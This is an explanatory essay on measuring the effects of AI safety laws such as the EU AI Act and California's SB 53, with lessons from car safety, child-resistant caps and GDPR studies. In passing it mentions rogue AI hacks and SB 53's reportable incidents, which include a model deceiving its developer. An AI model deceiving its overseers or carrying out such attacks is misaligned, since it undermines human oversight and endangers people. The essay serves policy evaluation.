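# Choosing outcome measures for judging AI safety rules after they take effect

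## What it means to judge an AI rule after the fact

Retrospective evaluation, which officials usually call ex post evaluation, examines what a law or regulation has changed since it took effect. An impact assessment, by contrast, is a forecast that a government writes beforehand. Retrospective evaluation of AI safety rules has barely begun. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and some of its main duties do not yet apply. California's law on the most capable AI models dates from September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. Over the next few years, officials in all these places must report on how their rules are working, and their findings will depend a good deal on what they measure.

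A hypothetical country passed a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. Developers volunteered 40 reports in the year before the law and filed 80 in the year after, and a newspaper ran the headline "AI safety law fails as incidents double".

The newspaper's figure is correct, but its conclusion does not follow, because the newspaper counted reports and wrote about incidents. A duty to report can double the number of reports even if the number of incidents stays the same, since developers start disclosing incidents they used to keep private. The editors also assumed that legislators wanted fewer incidents within a year. If legislators mainly wanted the regulator to hear of dangers early, 80 reports is closer to a good result than a bad one.

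Growth in AI use further complicates the comparison, because a law can prevent incidents even in a year when the total rises. Suppose someone could count every serious incident, reported or not, and found 200 in the year before the law and 240 in the year after. If AI use grew by half over the same period, and incidents would have grown in step with it, there would have been 300 without the law. Under those assumptions, the law prevented 60 incidents, a fifth of the expected total.

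A minister who cited the 80 reports as proof of the opposite, that AI has become safer, would make the same mistake of treating paperwork as a measure of safety.

A California case from September 2026 shows why an evaluator has to separate a law's scope from its effects. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state's law did not reach a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought the narrow drafting was a mistake. That is a fair complaint about the law's scope, but it is not evidence on whether the law's duties work for the conduct they do cover.

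### The basic terms

An *output* is something a rule directly produces, such as a safety report that a developer posts alongside a new model because the law requires one. Outputs are easy to count, which is why they fill official reports. A rule with no outputs is probably not operating.

An *outcome* is a change in the world that the rule may cause, such as a fall in the number of qualified applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects. Most rules have several outcomes, some unwelcome.

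The *target outcome* is the one that the rule's text and design aim to change. For a law that makes employers audit their hiring software for bias, it is less discrimination in hiring. If recruitment also becomes slower, an evaluator should record that as a drawback, but it does not settle whether the law met its aim. How close a result is to the target depends on the law. Published safety information is only an output of a law that aims to reduce injuries, but it is much closer to the target of California's law, whose drafters declared an intent to create more transparency.

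A *stand-in measure* is something observable that an evaluator uses in place of an outcome too rare, slow or hidden to measure. For example, an evaluator judging a rule against AI-assisted biological attacks can test what share of dangerous laboratory questions the models refuse to answer, and should not wait to count attacks. The test is useful only to the extent that refusals on it predict safety outside it, and evaluators need separate evidence that they do.

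The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the rule. For a rule that requires firms to label cloned voices, it is the number of people voice-cloning fraudsters would have cheated in the same year without the rule. No one can observe a counterfactual, including the 300 incidents in the invented country. The finding that the rule prevented 60 incidents depended entirely on the assumption that incidents grow at the same rate as use. An evaluator who expected them to grow by only 20 per cent would have projected 240 and found no effect.

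Estimates of an effect usually come with a *confidence interval*, a range that reflects how far off the estimate could be through chance alone. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. If an evaluator estimates that a rule led to 60 fewer incidents, with an interval from 130 fewer to 10 more, the data are consistent with a large benefit but also with none. A wrong guess about the counterfactual can also put the true effect outside the interval.

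### Who must review AI rules, and when

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, *Evaluation and Review*, requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate and review the act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, divides this work among three state agencies. New York and Illinois each assign it to one body.

| Law | Who reports | When | What the report must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
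| EU AI Act | Commission | Every year | Whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changes |
| EU AI Act | Commission | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Gaps in the lists and in supervision; authorities' resources, fines, technical standards, firms entering the market |
| EU AI Act | Commission | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including how enforcement works and whether the EU needs a dedicated agency |
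| EU AI Act | Commission | By 2 August 2031 | Enforcement during the first years |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Every year from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised totals on critical safety incidents |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | By 1 January 2027, then every year | Whether the definitions of covered models and developers need updating |
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | Every year from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised totals on whistleblower reports |
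| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every year from 1 January 2028 | Incident totals, other safety information, recommended changes to the law |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | State emergency management agency | By 1 January 2029, then every year | Incident totals, other safety information, recommended changes to the law |

In July 2026 EU lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) to make the AI Act easier to comply with. They kept the original review dates in Article 112 but postponed the duties that the Commission is to review. Providers of AI for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, were to meet the new requirements from August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the requirements now start on 2 August 2028. The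 Commission's first broad report is due that same day, only eight months after the Annex III duties begin.

There will be even less evidence than those dates suggest. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, and public authorities' existing systems have until August 2030 to comply. Many of the high-risk systems in use in mid-2028 will therefore not be covered, so a survey of harm across all of them could show almost no change even if the duties work well where they apply. The bans on certain practices are better suited to early evaluation, since most of them have applied since February 2025.

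Article 112 also requires the Commission's 2028 report to pay specific attention to the authorities' staff and money, the fines they impose, the technical standards adopted, and the number of firms, including small ones, that enter the market. Staff and money are resources, fines and standards are outputs, and market entry is an outcome but has little to do with safety. Health, safety and fundamental rights appear only in a later paragraph, which requires the Commission to consider the effect of AI systems on them, rather than the effect of the law, when it proposes amendments. The Commission can still estimate whether the Act has reduced harm, but it could cover every item on the list without doing so.

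The annual check has an even narrower use. When lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026, they cited the duty to keep the list of banned practices under review. The check was useful for finding a gap in the list, but it does not show whether the existing bans have changed anyone's behaviour. The Commission also plans a "fitness check" of the EU's digital laws as a whole, which will concentrate on their cumulative impact (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

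California's first reports arrive much sooner. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Broadly, an incident qualifies only if it involves a death, an injury, damage above a billion dollars, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A total of zero in January 2027 could therefore follow a year of alarming hacks that killed or injured no one. The state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) lists the incident report as annual with no end date, so a long series may eventually build up. But none of the three California agencies has to assess whether harm fell, or whether the law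 contributed to any decline.

New York's counterpart, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same core definition and deadline. These similarities make the states easier to compare, but a developer may have to report a single event to all three. Because the published totals are anonymous, a researcher who adds them up could unknowingly count that event three times.

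Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits from January 2028. The auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied and how its internal controls work, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days. These summaries will be the most detailed public information that any of the three laws produces. But the audits cover compliance with duties to write, follow and publish safety plans, so even a finding of full compliance would be little evidence of how much harm those plans prevent. The underlying incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, so outside evaluators will have to work from the totals.

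Legislators and governors are changing AI rules without waiting for evaluations of their effects. The Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties had started, and Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews (2025) that the process bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. In the text, lawmakers cited delays in standards and national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than they had expected. These findings concern cost and readiness and may well justify a delay, but they are not evidence about safety.

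After alarm over rogue AI incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies had until 16 November to make recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and expanded incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Two days after that deadline, and six weeks before the first SB 53 report was due, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Acting quickly on a visible danger is defensible, but it makes the evaluator's job harder. A wider definition of a reportable incident would break the series of incident counts just as it begins,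 and any later rise in the totals would reflect both the new definition and any real change in the number of incidents.

### How rarely governments look back

Laws in other fields also get little evaluation after they take effect. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveys how its members make and review regulation, and scores their ex post evaluation of primary laws from 0 to 4. The average was 1.34 in 2024, up from 0.89 in 2014. Only nine of the 38 countries with data, along with the EU, scored 2 or more. The weakest of the score's four equal parts was oversight and quality control, at 0.25 out of 1, so often nobody is responsible for checking the quality of the evaluations that do take place.

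Seven of the 38 OECD countries require periodic evaluation of all primary laws, four more require it for major ones, thirteen require it for some, and fourteen have no requirement. The OECD warns that without a system, governments may choose which laws to evaluate for political reasons or in reaction to a failure. Evaluating in reaction to a failure matters for AI because a government that evaluates only after a disaster uses an unusually bad year as its baseline, and the next year will probably look better whatever the law does.

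Guidance for officials has spread faster than the duty to use it. Ten countries offered their officials guidance on ex post evaluation in 2014 and 26 did in 2024, while the score for systematic adoption rose by only about 0.06. The OECD also presents evaluation partly as a way to remove unnecessary burdens on business, and a more recent OECD report recommends more of it to simplify existing rules. Any honest evaluation should include costs. But costs are far easier to document than accidents that did not happen, and an evaluator assigned to find burdens will find them without any benefits to weigh against them.

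### The evaluator's tasks

1. Find the target outcome in the rule's text and design, and write out the steps that should lead from the legal duty to that outcome.
2. Read the numbers that the rule generates, such as compliance rates and incident counts, for what they actually record.
3. Where the target harm is rare, slow or hidden, choose a stand-in measure and gather evidence that it moves when the harm does.
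4. Estimate the counterfactual, using places or firms that the rule affects less, if there are any.
5. State a verdict and its uncertainty, on measures chosen before the results came in.

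## Three technology rules and the measures that misjudged them

AI safety rules have almost no record yet, so the best evidence on how evaluators go wrong comes from older technology rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists studied two American rules, one on car design and one on medicine bottles, and reported that neither had clearly made people safer. Later researchers used other measures and concluded that both had saved many lives. Research on the European Union's newer data protection law has a different problem, because economists have studied the law's costs to businesses far more than whether it protected anyone's privacy.

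### Car safety standards

In the mid to late 1960s the US federal government required safety features in new cars to reduce deaths and serious injuries on the roads. According to Econlib, an economics website, they included seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windscreen that is hard to penetrate, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel.

In a 1975 journal article, the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether the features had saved lives. He worked out how highway death rates had moved with economic and other variables before the rules, then projected those patterns forward to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. The actual number of deaths was about the same as his estimate, so he concluded that the standards had saved no lives on balance.

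Peltzman thought the features gave some protection in a crash, but that drivers had responded to them. He reasoned that someone less likely to die in a collision has less to lose by hurrying, so some drivers take more risks and have more crashes, harming pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a longer treatment for a Washington think tank, he described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. Economists now call this response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

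The result spread quickly. Business Week devoted much of a two-page article to it in June 1975. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported general agreement at a conference that the findings were "the most reliable data available at present for making policy decisions" on safety regulation.

Critics soon attacked the data and the model. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates combined too many kinds of deaths and that he used poor proxies for their causes. Suppose a country has 10,000 deaths a year among people outside cars, including 1,000 motorcyclists, and the number of motorcycles then triples. If the risk per motorcycle stays the same, the total rises to 12,000 without any car driver behaving differently. An evaluator who sees only the total could mistake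 the increase for evidence that people drive safer cars more recklessly. When Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, and dropped the proxies he thought distorted the results, it pointed to fewer deaths under regulation. He found no evidence that drivers of regulated cars took more risks.

In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), H. C. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to support predictions, a serious fault in a study that depended on a projection. The time-series results also disagreed on important factors with the cross-sectional results, which compare places at a single time. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, then showed that reasonable changes to the model greatly changed the result. Their own analysis of death rates implied that the standards had saved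 tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. An evaluator should be cautious about that estimate for the same reason, since it also came from a statistical model.

A simpler difficulty was that old cars stay on the road for years, so national deaths in 1972 included many people in cars built before the standards. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that writes the standards, estimated that the technologies saved 2,178 car and light-truck occupants in 1972, about 5 per cent of the 42,281 who would have died without them. A projection of deaths without the technologies that was 5 per cent too low would have hidden the entire saving. Actual occupant deaths sometimes changed by more than that from one year to the next. They fell by 6 per cent between 1969 and 1970, and by almost 20 per cent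 between 1973 and 1974, during an energy crisis.

Kahane estimated that vehicle safety features saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. He based this on federal records of crash deaths rather than a projected trend. He looked up which safety features each vehicle had and estimated how many more people would have died in the same kinds of crash without those features.

Kahane's own example begins with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology, none of them wearing a belt. NHTSA had estimated that energy-absorbing steering columns reduce such deaths by 12.1 per cent, which leaves 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remaining risk by 42 per cent for drivers who wear them, which leaves 510, and frontal air bags cut that by a further 25.3 per cent, which leaves 381. With real data, Kahane works backwards from the deaths. If 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes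 in modern cars with all three features, he infers that another 619 survived because of those features.

His annual estimates for the 1970s add up to about 29,000 lives, which fits Graham and Garber's "tens of thousands" even though the methods are quite different. The agreement is reassuring, but people who quote the figure tend to leave out two of its limits.

More importantly, the method assumes that the same drivers would drive the same way on the same roads with or without the safety technology. It counts pedestrians saved by better brakes but not pedestrians killed by drivers who take more risks because they are wearing seat belts. If Peltzman was right about behaviour, the 613,501 figure would be too high, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it.

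The other limit is that Kahane's total includes lives saved by features that manufacturers installed before the federal standards or without being required to. Of those lives, 115 were saved in 1960, eight years before the first federal standards applied. The largest jump came after states passed laws requiring people to wear belts. Annual lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mostly because people began wearing belts that had been in their cars for years. To measure the effect of the federal standards, an evaluator also has to estimate which features carmakers would have fitted anyway, which can't be determined from the total of 613,501.

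Peltzman's concern about driving still has defenders. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most of the field uses data that cannot detect a change in behaviour. Their point is easiest to see as a multiplication:

probability of dying = probability of a crash × probability of dying if there is a crash

Researchers who work from crash tests or police accident reports can estimate only the last term. Suppose a belt halves it, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If belted drivers crash as often as before, their risk of dying also halves. If feeling safer makes them crash 20 per cent more often, their risk falls by 40 per cent. They would have to crash twice as often for the benefit to disappear. Selection can also bias the estimate, because cautious people are more likely to buckle up, and an evaluator may credit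 the belt with the effect of their caution.

Maheshri and Winston collect widely differing estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths. Crash tests and crash records imply a reduction of around 40 to 60 per cent. Comparisons of whole states that adopted belt laws at different times give 4 to 9 per cent. Peltzman's estimate, which includes pedestrian deaths, was zero. Maheshri and Winston take the gap as a sign of how much the crash-based methods overstate the benefit.

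Part of the gap arises because the crash studies estimate how much a belt protects its wearer, while the state studies mostly estimate how a law affects all road deaths, and a law changes the habits of only some drivers. Suppose a law raises belt use from 30 to 50 per cent, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45 per cent. Occupant deaths would then fall by about 10 per cent with no change in driving. Total road deaths would fall by a smaller percentage, because belts do not directly affect pedestrian deaths. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies estimate different things but do not think this can account for the gap. Judging by this arithmetic, the difference could account for much of the gap.

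They also point out that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 per cent between 2000 and 2023 while road deaths fell by only about 2 per cent. They say this comparison holds nothing else constant. It also depends on the end year, since in Kahane's tables deaths among car and light-truck occupants fell by a third between 2000 and 2012.

There is better evidence for some change in behaviour. Winston, Maheshri and a colleague found in 2006 that drivers' extra risk-taking appeared to offset the benefits of early air bags and antilock brakes. More recently, Maheshri and Winston found that driver-assistance systems reduced accidents by 11 to 14 per cent, and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third, net of any change in how people drove. So the dispute today is mostly about how much behaviour changes. Maheshri and Winston accept that state belt laws eventually worked, but they argue that officials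 expected too much of them and ignored the burden on people who did not want to buckle up.

### Child-resistant caps

The US Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970 to stop young children from swallowing medicines and household chemicals. Aspirin needed child-resistant packaging from 1972, and most oral prescription drugs from 1974. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which administers the act, now requires such packaging for about 30 product categories.

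The economist Kip Viscusi studied how often children were poisoned. Aspirin poisonings had been falling for years before the caps arrived, and he found no significant further drop attributable to them. Poisonings from other painkillers turned upward after 1972. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, concluded that any benefit from the commission's rules was too small to estimate reliably.

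He thought parents were responsible for the disappointing result. In his view, some left the caps off because they were hard to open, while others came to rely on the caps and grew careless about storing medicines, including those without a safety cap. Peltzman suspected similar behaviour among drivers. Advocates of lighter regulation readily took up the argument about caps, and a commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, treated the failure of the cap rule as established.

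Gregory Rodgers of the CPSC counted deaths instead. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996), he applied a regression model to annual death rates for children under five from 1964 to 1992 to separate the effect of the packaging from other influences. He estimated that the packaging had reduced deaths from oral prescription drugs by about 45 per cent, compared with the level expected without it. In a later study he estimated a 34 per cent reduction for aspirin.

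Both sets of findings can be correct, because most poisonings are far from fatal. For every young child who died of accidental poisoning between 1979 and 1982, about 300 went to hospital, according to CDC, the US public health agency. For 1989, CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) reports 55 deaths and nearly a million calls to poison centres about actual or near-miss child poisonings.

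A cap that takes a child several minutes to defeat may mean that the child swallows two tablets instead of twenty before a parent walks in. Suppose that 100 children die from poisoning and 30,000 go to hospital each year in one country, and that the caps halve the deaths but every child still goes to hospital. An evaluator counting hospital cases would see 30,000 both before and after, and would report that the caps did nothing. Even if the 50 survivors had never opened the bottle, hospital cases would have fallen by only a sixth of 1 per cent, which is too little for any ordinary study to detect.

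The difference in severity may not explain everything. Viscusi and Rodgers also studied different products over different periods, and Rodgers had about another decade of data. Deaths are an imperfect measure too, because better treatment for poisoning would reduce them even if just as many children swallowed the tablets. The commission's staff dealt with part of this problem in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, which estimated that caps on aspirin and prescription medicines had saved about 700 children, after allowing for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. Allowing for the general decline would account for better emergency care overall, but not for an advance specific to poisoning. The staff were also evaluating their own agency's work.

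Figures on less severe harm offer an independent check. CDC's *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children* reports that emergency-room visits by under-fives for products that needed safety packaging fell from an estimated 48,000 in 1974 to 34,000 in 1981, while visits for other products rose from 51,000 to 56,000. If the rule had made parents careless about unregulated products, it would have caused some of those 5,000 extra visits. Even if it caused all of them, there were still 9,000 fewer visits overall. This makes it hard to argue that carelessness cancelled the benefit, but it doesn't prove that the caps worked, because the series starts after the aspirin rule and cannot show how fast visits were already falling.

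Viscusi attributed the rise in poisonings from other painkillers to parents becoming less careful. But families could instead have bought more of these painkillers, and children would then have come across more open bottles even if parents were just as careful as before. An evaluator would need poisonings per package sold to distinguish the two explanations.

The most dramatic figure in this case, the fall in child poisoning deaths, is a poor measure of what safety caps achieved. Qin (2020), in *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018*, reports that annual deaths of under-fives from medicines and household chemicals fell from 216 to 17, or 92 per cent. But deaths had already fallen by 31 per cent in 1973, before the prescription-drug rule applied. Officials also changed the system for classifying causes of death in 1979 and 1999. By 2016, 20 of the 30 deaths were in a category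 covering narcotics and hallucinogens, which can include illegal drugs that never had a cap. Qin warns that without examining the death certificates, nobody can tell what share of the remaining deaths packaging could have prevented.

### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people in the EU rights to see, correct, delete and move the personal data that organisations hold on them. Firms need a legal basis for using such data, such as the person's consent, and should collect no more than they need. They must report data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater.

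The law is meant to make organisations process less personal data and keep it more securely. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the literature five years after the law took effect and finds that the studies largely document harm to firms. Johnson suggests that researchers have "perhaps neglected the intended consequences". The table groups some of the results he gathers by what an evaluator can learn from each.

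| What researchers measured | What they found | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital deals for EU technology firms, compared with the US | Down 26% | Cost |
| Profit margins in data-intensive EU sectors | Down 1.9% | Cost |
| Cost of storing data | Up by the equivalent of a 20% tax | Cost |
| UK sectors under closer regulatory scrutiny | 12% less market entry, 13% more exit | Cost |
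| German firms' views of data protection and innovation | 35.0% hampered, 4.7% the opposite | Cost |
| Data that EU firms stored in Microsoft's cloud, compared with the US | Down 26% in the second year | Privacy, indirectly |
| Websites' use of outside technology vendors | Down at first, back within a few months | Privacy, indirectly |
| Norwegian students' awareness of privacy and sense of control | No increase | Privacy |
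| Value that Polish students put on four of the new rights, before the law applied | €6.50 per person per month | Privacy |

The cost findings are useful, and some are solid. Surveys of firms, accounting data and cloud records all point to compliance costs, and many researchers found that the burden fell hardest on small firms. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Peukert and colleagues, tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. The sites cut their connections to web technology providers, and the market for those services became more concentrated, with Google gaining share while most of its competitors lost it. An evaluator who cares about competition should take that result seriously.

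Other cost figures are less certain. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues used data on 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the law and found that the number of new apps launched fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, fell by about a third in the long run.

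Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns argued in a University of Oxford response (2022) that the paper had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so its figure for app exits was probably too high. They thought other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better. The objection is strong because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes to the store in the same months. It casts more doubt on the size of the estimate than on its direction, because the paper also used a survey of German app developers to support its interpretation.

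The number of lost apps, whatever the correct figure, cannot show whether the law worked. Janßen and colleagues are careful to set the benefits aside, writing "whatever the privacy benefits of GDPR" before describing the costs. But NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same work, also reports that European apps became less intrusive.

*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022), the study closest to the law's purpose, used records from a company that tracks shoppers across online travel sites to target offers at them. After the law required people to opt in, the company observed 12.5 per cent fewer consumers. But it could track the remaining consumers for longer, and their average value to advertisers rose, which made up for part of the company's loss.

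Part of the explanation is what privacy-conscious people did before the law. Some regularly deleted their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors, so one person appeared in the data as several strangers with short histories. After the law they could refuse tracking altogether, which left cleaner records of everyone else and made the remaining consumers easier to predict. The 12.5 per cent therefore reflects a real privacy gain for those who refused, though it may overstate how many people they were, since one shopper who deleted cookies could be counted more than once. Those who consented may have ended up with less privacy than before, which a single average would hide.

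Laws about data can also distort the data that evaluators use. Johnson describes work by Goldberg and colleagues on Adobe Analytics, software that many websites use to count visits and sales. Recorded activity fell by about 12 per cent after the GDPR, but not all of that was lost business, because visitors who used their new right to refuse tracking disappeared from the count even if they kept reading pages and buying products. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that the true loss of page views and online revenue was at least about 0.5 per cent.

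Privacy measures are lacking partly because harm to privacy is hard to measure. Nobody keeps a central record of how much personal data firms hold, and a fall in that amount would only be a proxy for less harm to people. The same 26 per cent fall in cloud storage can also be seen as a loss to a firm and a gain to its customers. The number of reported data breaches would not help, because the law requires firms to report more of them. Some harm can be measured, though. Johnson cites a study of American states that began to require firms to disclose breaches, which found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 per cent. Because identity theft directly affects people, a fall in it is much closer to the purpose of a data protection law than the number of venture deals.

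Weak enforcement also makes the law's effects harder to judge. Regulators did not fine the online advertising industry for its handling of consent until the end of 2020, so studies of websites in 2018 and 2019 measured the law's effects before many firms were following it. A temporary fall in tracking may be a poor guide to what the same law could do with more inspectors.

People have still judged the law by its economic harms. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, a law review article, uses measures of market performance and reports worrying effects on start-ups, innovation and concentration. These are fair subjects for a report on digital markets, but the article barely assesses the law's effect on privacy, so a reader could easily conclude from it that a privacy law had failed without learning much about what it did for privacy.

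### Where the verdicts went wrong

Peltzman chose the wrong level of aggregation. The standards changed new cars, but he judged them by national death rates that mixed new cars with old ones, and pedestrians with motorcyclists. An evaluator could make the same mistake with AI by judging a law that covers a few frontier developers by the total number of incidents involving any AI system. Finer data can also mislead. Maheshri and Winston object that police reports describe individual crashes in detail but leave out every crash that did not happen. The data have to be fine enough to separate what the rule covers from what it does not, and broad enough to include the people it protected from harm.

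The caps were misjudged because the measure counted poisonings of every severity. Total poisonings are a sensible measure of how careful parents are, but a poor measure of whether children die. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI rule meant to prevent catastrophes, because reports of chatbots giving bad advice will always outnumber disasters. A count made up mostly of those reports could stay flat or rise even if the rule was working. Counting only severe outcomes gives smaller numbers, which chance affects more.

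With the GDPR, the mistake is mainly in how people read the studies. A fall in investment is a cost, which should be measured separately from whether the law protected people. Evaluators of AI rules will be tempted early to make the same mistake, because the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to report on the number of firms entering the market. If that number falls, someone will call the Act a failure before anyone has checked whether the remaining firms discriminate less.

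All three mistakes made a rule look worse than the evidence justified, but a badly chosen measure can just as easily make a rule look better, as probably happened with the hygiene grades that some cities require restaurants to display.

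## Working out what a rule is meant to change

Peltzman counted all road deaths and Viscusi counted poisonings of every severity, and neither count closely matched what the rule being studied could change. An evaluator of an AI rule can lower the risk of the same mismatch by writing down, before collecting data, the steps through which the rule is supposed to work. This chain from a legal duty to less harm is the rule's *theory of change*. Writing one involves five tasks.

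1. Read the purpose clause, where the drafters state their aims, and then read every duty.
2. For each duty, write down the conduct it should change, the hazard that the new conduct should reduce, and the harm that should then become rarer.
3. Name something observable for each link in that chain.
4. Mark the links that the rule claims to move, and put a date beside each.
5. List side effects and costs in separate accounts.

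The evaluator needs the duties as well as the purpose clause because drafters can put any aim in a purpose clause without obliging anyone to act on it. The duties show what the law can achieve. If no duty serves a stated aim, the evaluator should record that as a gap in the law's design rather than look for an effect the law has no way to cause.

The rule discussed earlier requires firms to label cloned voices. The conduct is adding an audible notice, the hazard is a fake voice that nobody recognises as fake, and the harm is the money that fraudsters take. An evaluator can sample voice services for the notice, run listening tests to see whether people understand it, and collect fraud losses from banks. If, for example, compliant services produce 60 per cent of the cloned voices used in fraud, the notice alerts half of the intended victims, and cloned voices account for 40 per cent of phone-fraud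 losses, total losses fall by 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). A critic who expected losses to halve would call the rule a failure, although each step worked fairly well.

The sum also assumes that fraudsters do not switch to services that ignore the rule. If they do, the first number drops, and an evaluator tracking it will notice long before the banks publish their figures. Timing also matters because firms can add a notice within weeks, but annual fraud statistics might take 18 months to cover a full year under the rule. An account of the rule's burdens would include those on people who have lost their speech and use a synthetic copy of their own voice, because they now have to begin every phone call with a warning.

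### SB 53, duty by duty

California's SB 53 opens with sixteen legislative findings, several of which state aims. The Legislature wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, and to inform authorities promptly of emerging dangers. It declared its intent to create more transparency, and added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. It also said the act aims to address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The act is therefore meant to increase transparency in the near term and ultimately to reduce catastrophes.

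The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a count of published frameworks would mostly reflect what they did before the law. Legislators complained that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, so the law should have made reporting more consistent and complete.

| Duty | Who must comply | What it should change | What an evaluator can observe |
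|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | Companies keep specific safety promises | Changes in the wording; breaches that come to light |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Outsiders can check claims about risk | Results, outside evaluators' role, redactions |
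| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Officials learn about models before release | What officials learned and did |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Officials hear early enough to respond | Whether the report came before the news |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | People can rely on published claims | Claims that later evidence contradicts |
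| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones add an anonymous channel | Staff pass on dangers they see | Disclosures that told officials something new |

The framework duty gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must describe their approach to ten topics, including how they decide that a model could be dangerous and how they stop outsiders from stealing it. The law sets no level of safety that the framework must reach. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in this group. Vague promises are hard to break, so an evaluator who counted violations might give the most evasive developer the best ranking. Changes in the framework's wording are a better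 measure. Developers must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so an evaluator can compare versions and see whether the promises become more or less precise.

The duty on internal use has a similar weakness. Developers must send officials a summary of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk, every three months by default or on a schedule they propose. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that a company has a reason to skip assessments, or do them less rigorously, if only an assessment triggers a report and the law sets no minimum standard for one. A fall in the number of summaries could therefore mean that companies found less risk or that they looked less carefully. The evaluator should ask how many assessments each developer made and how thorough they were, though only officials can answer because the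 summaries are confidential.

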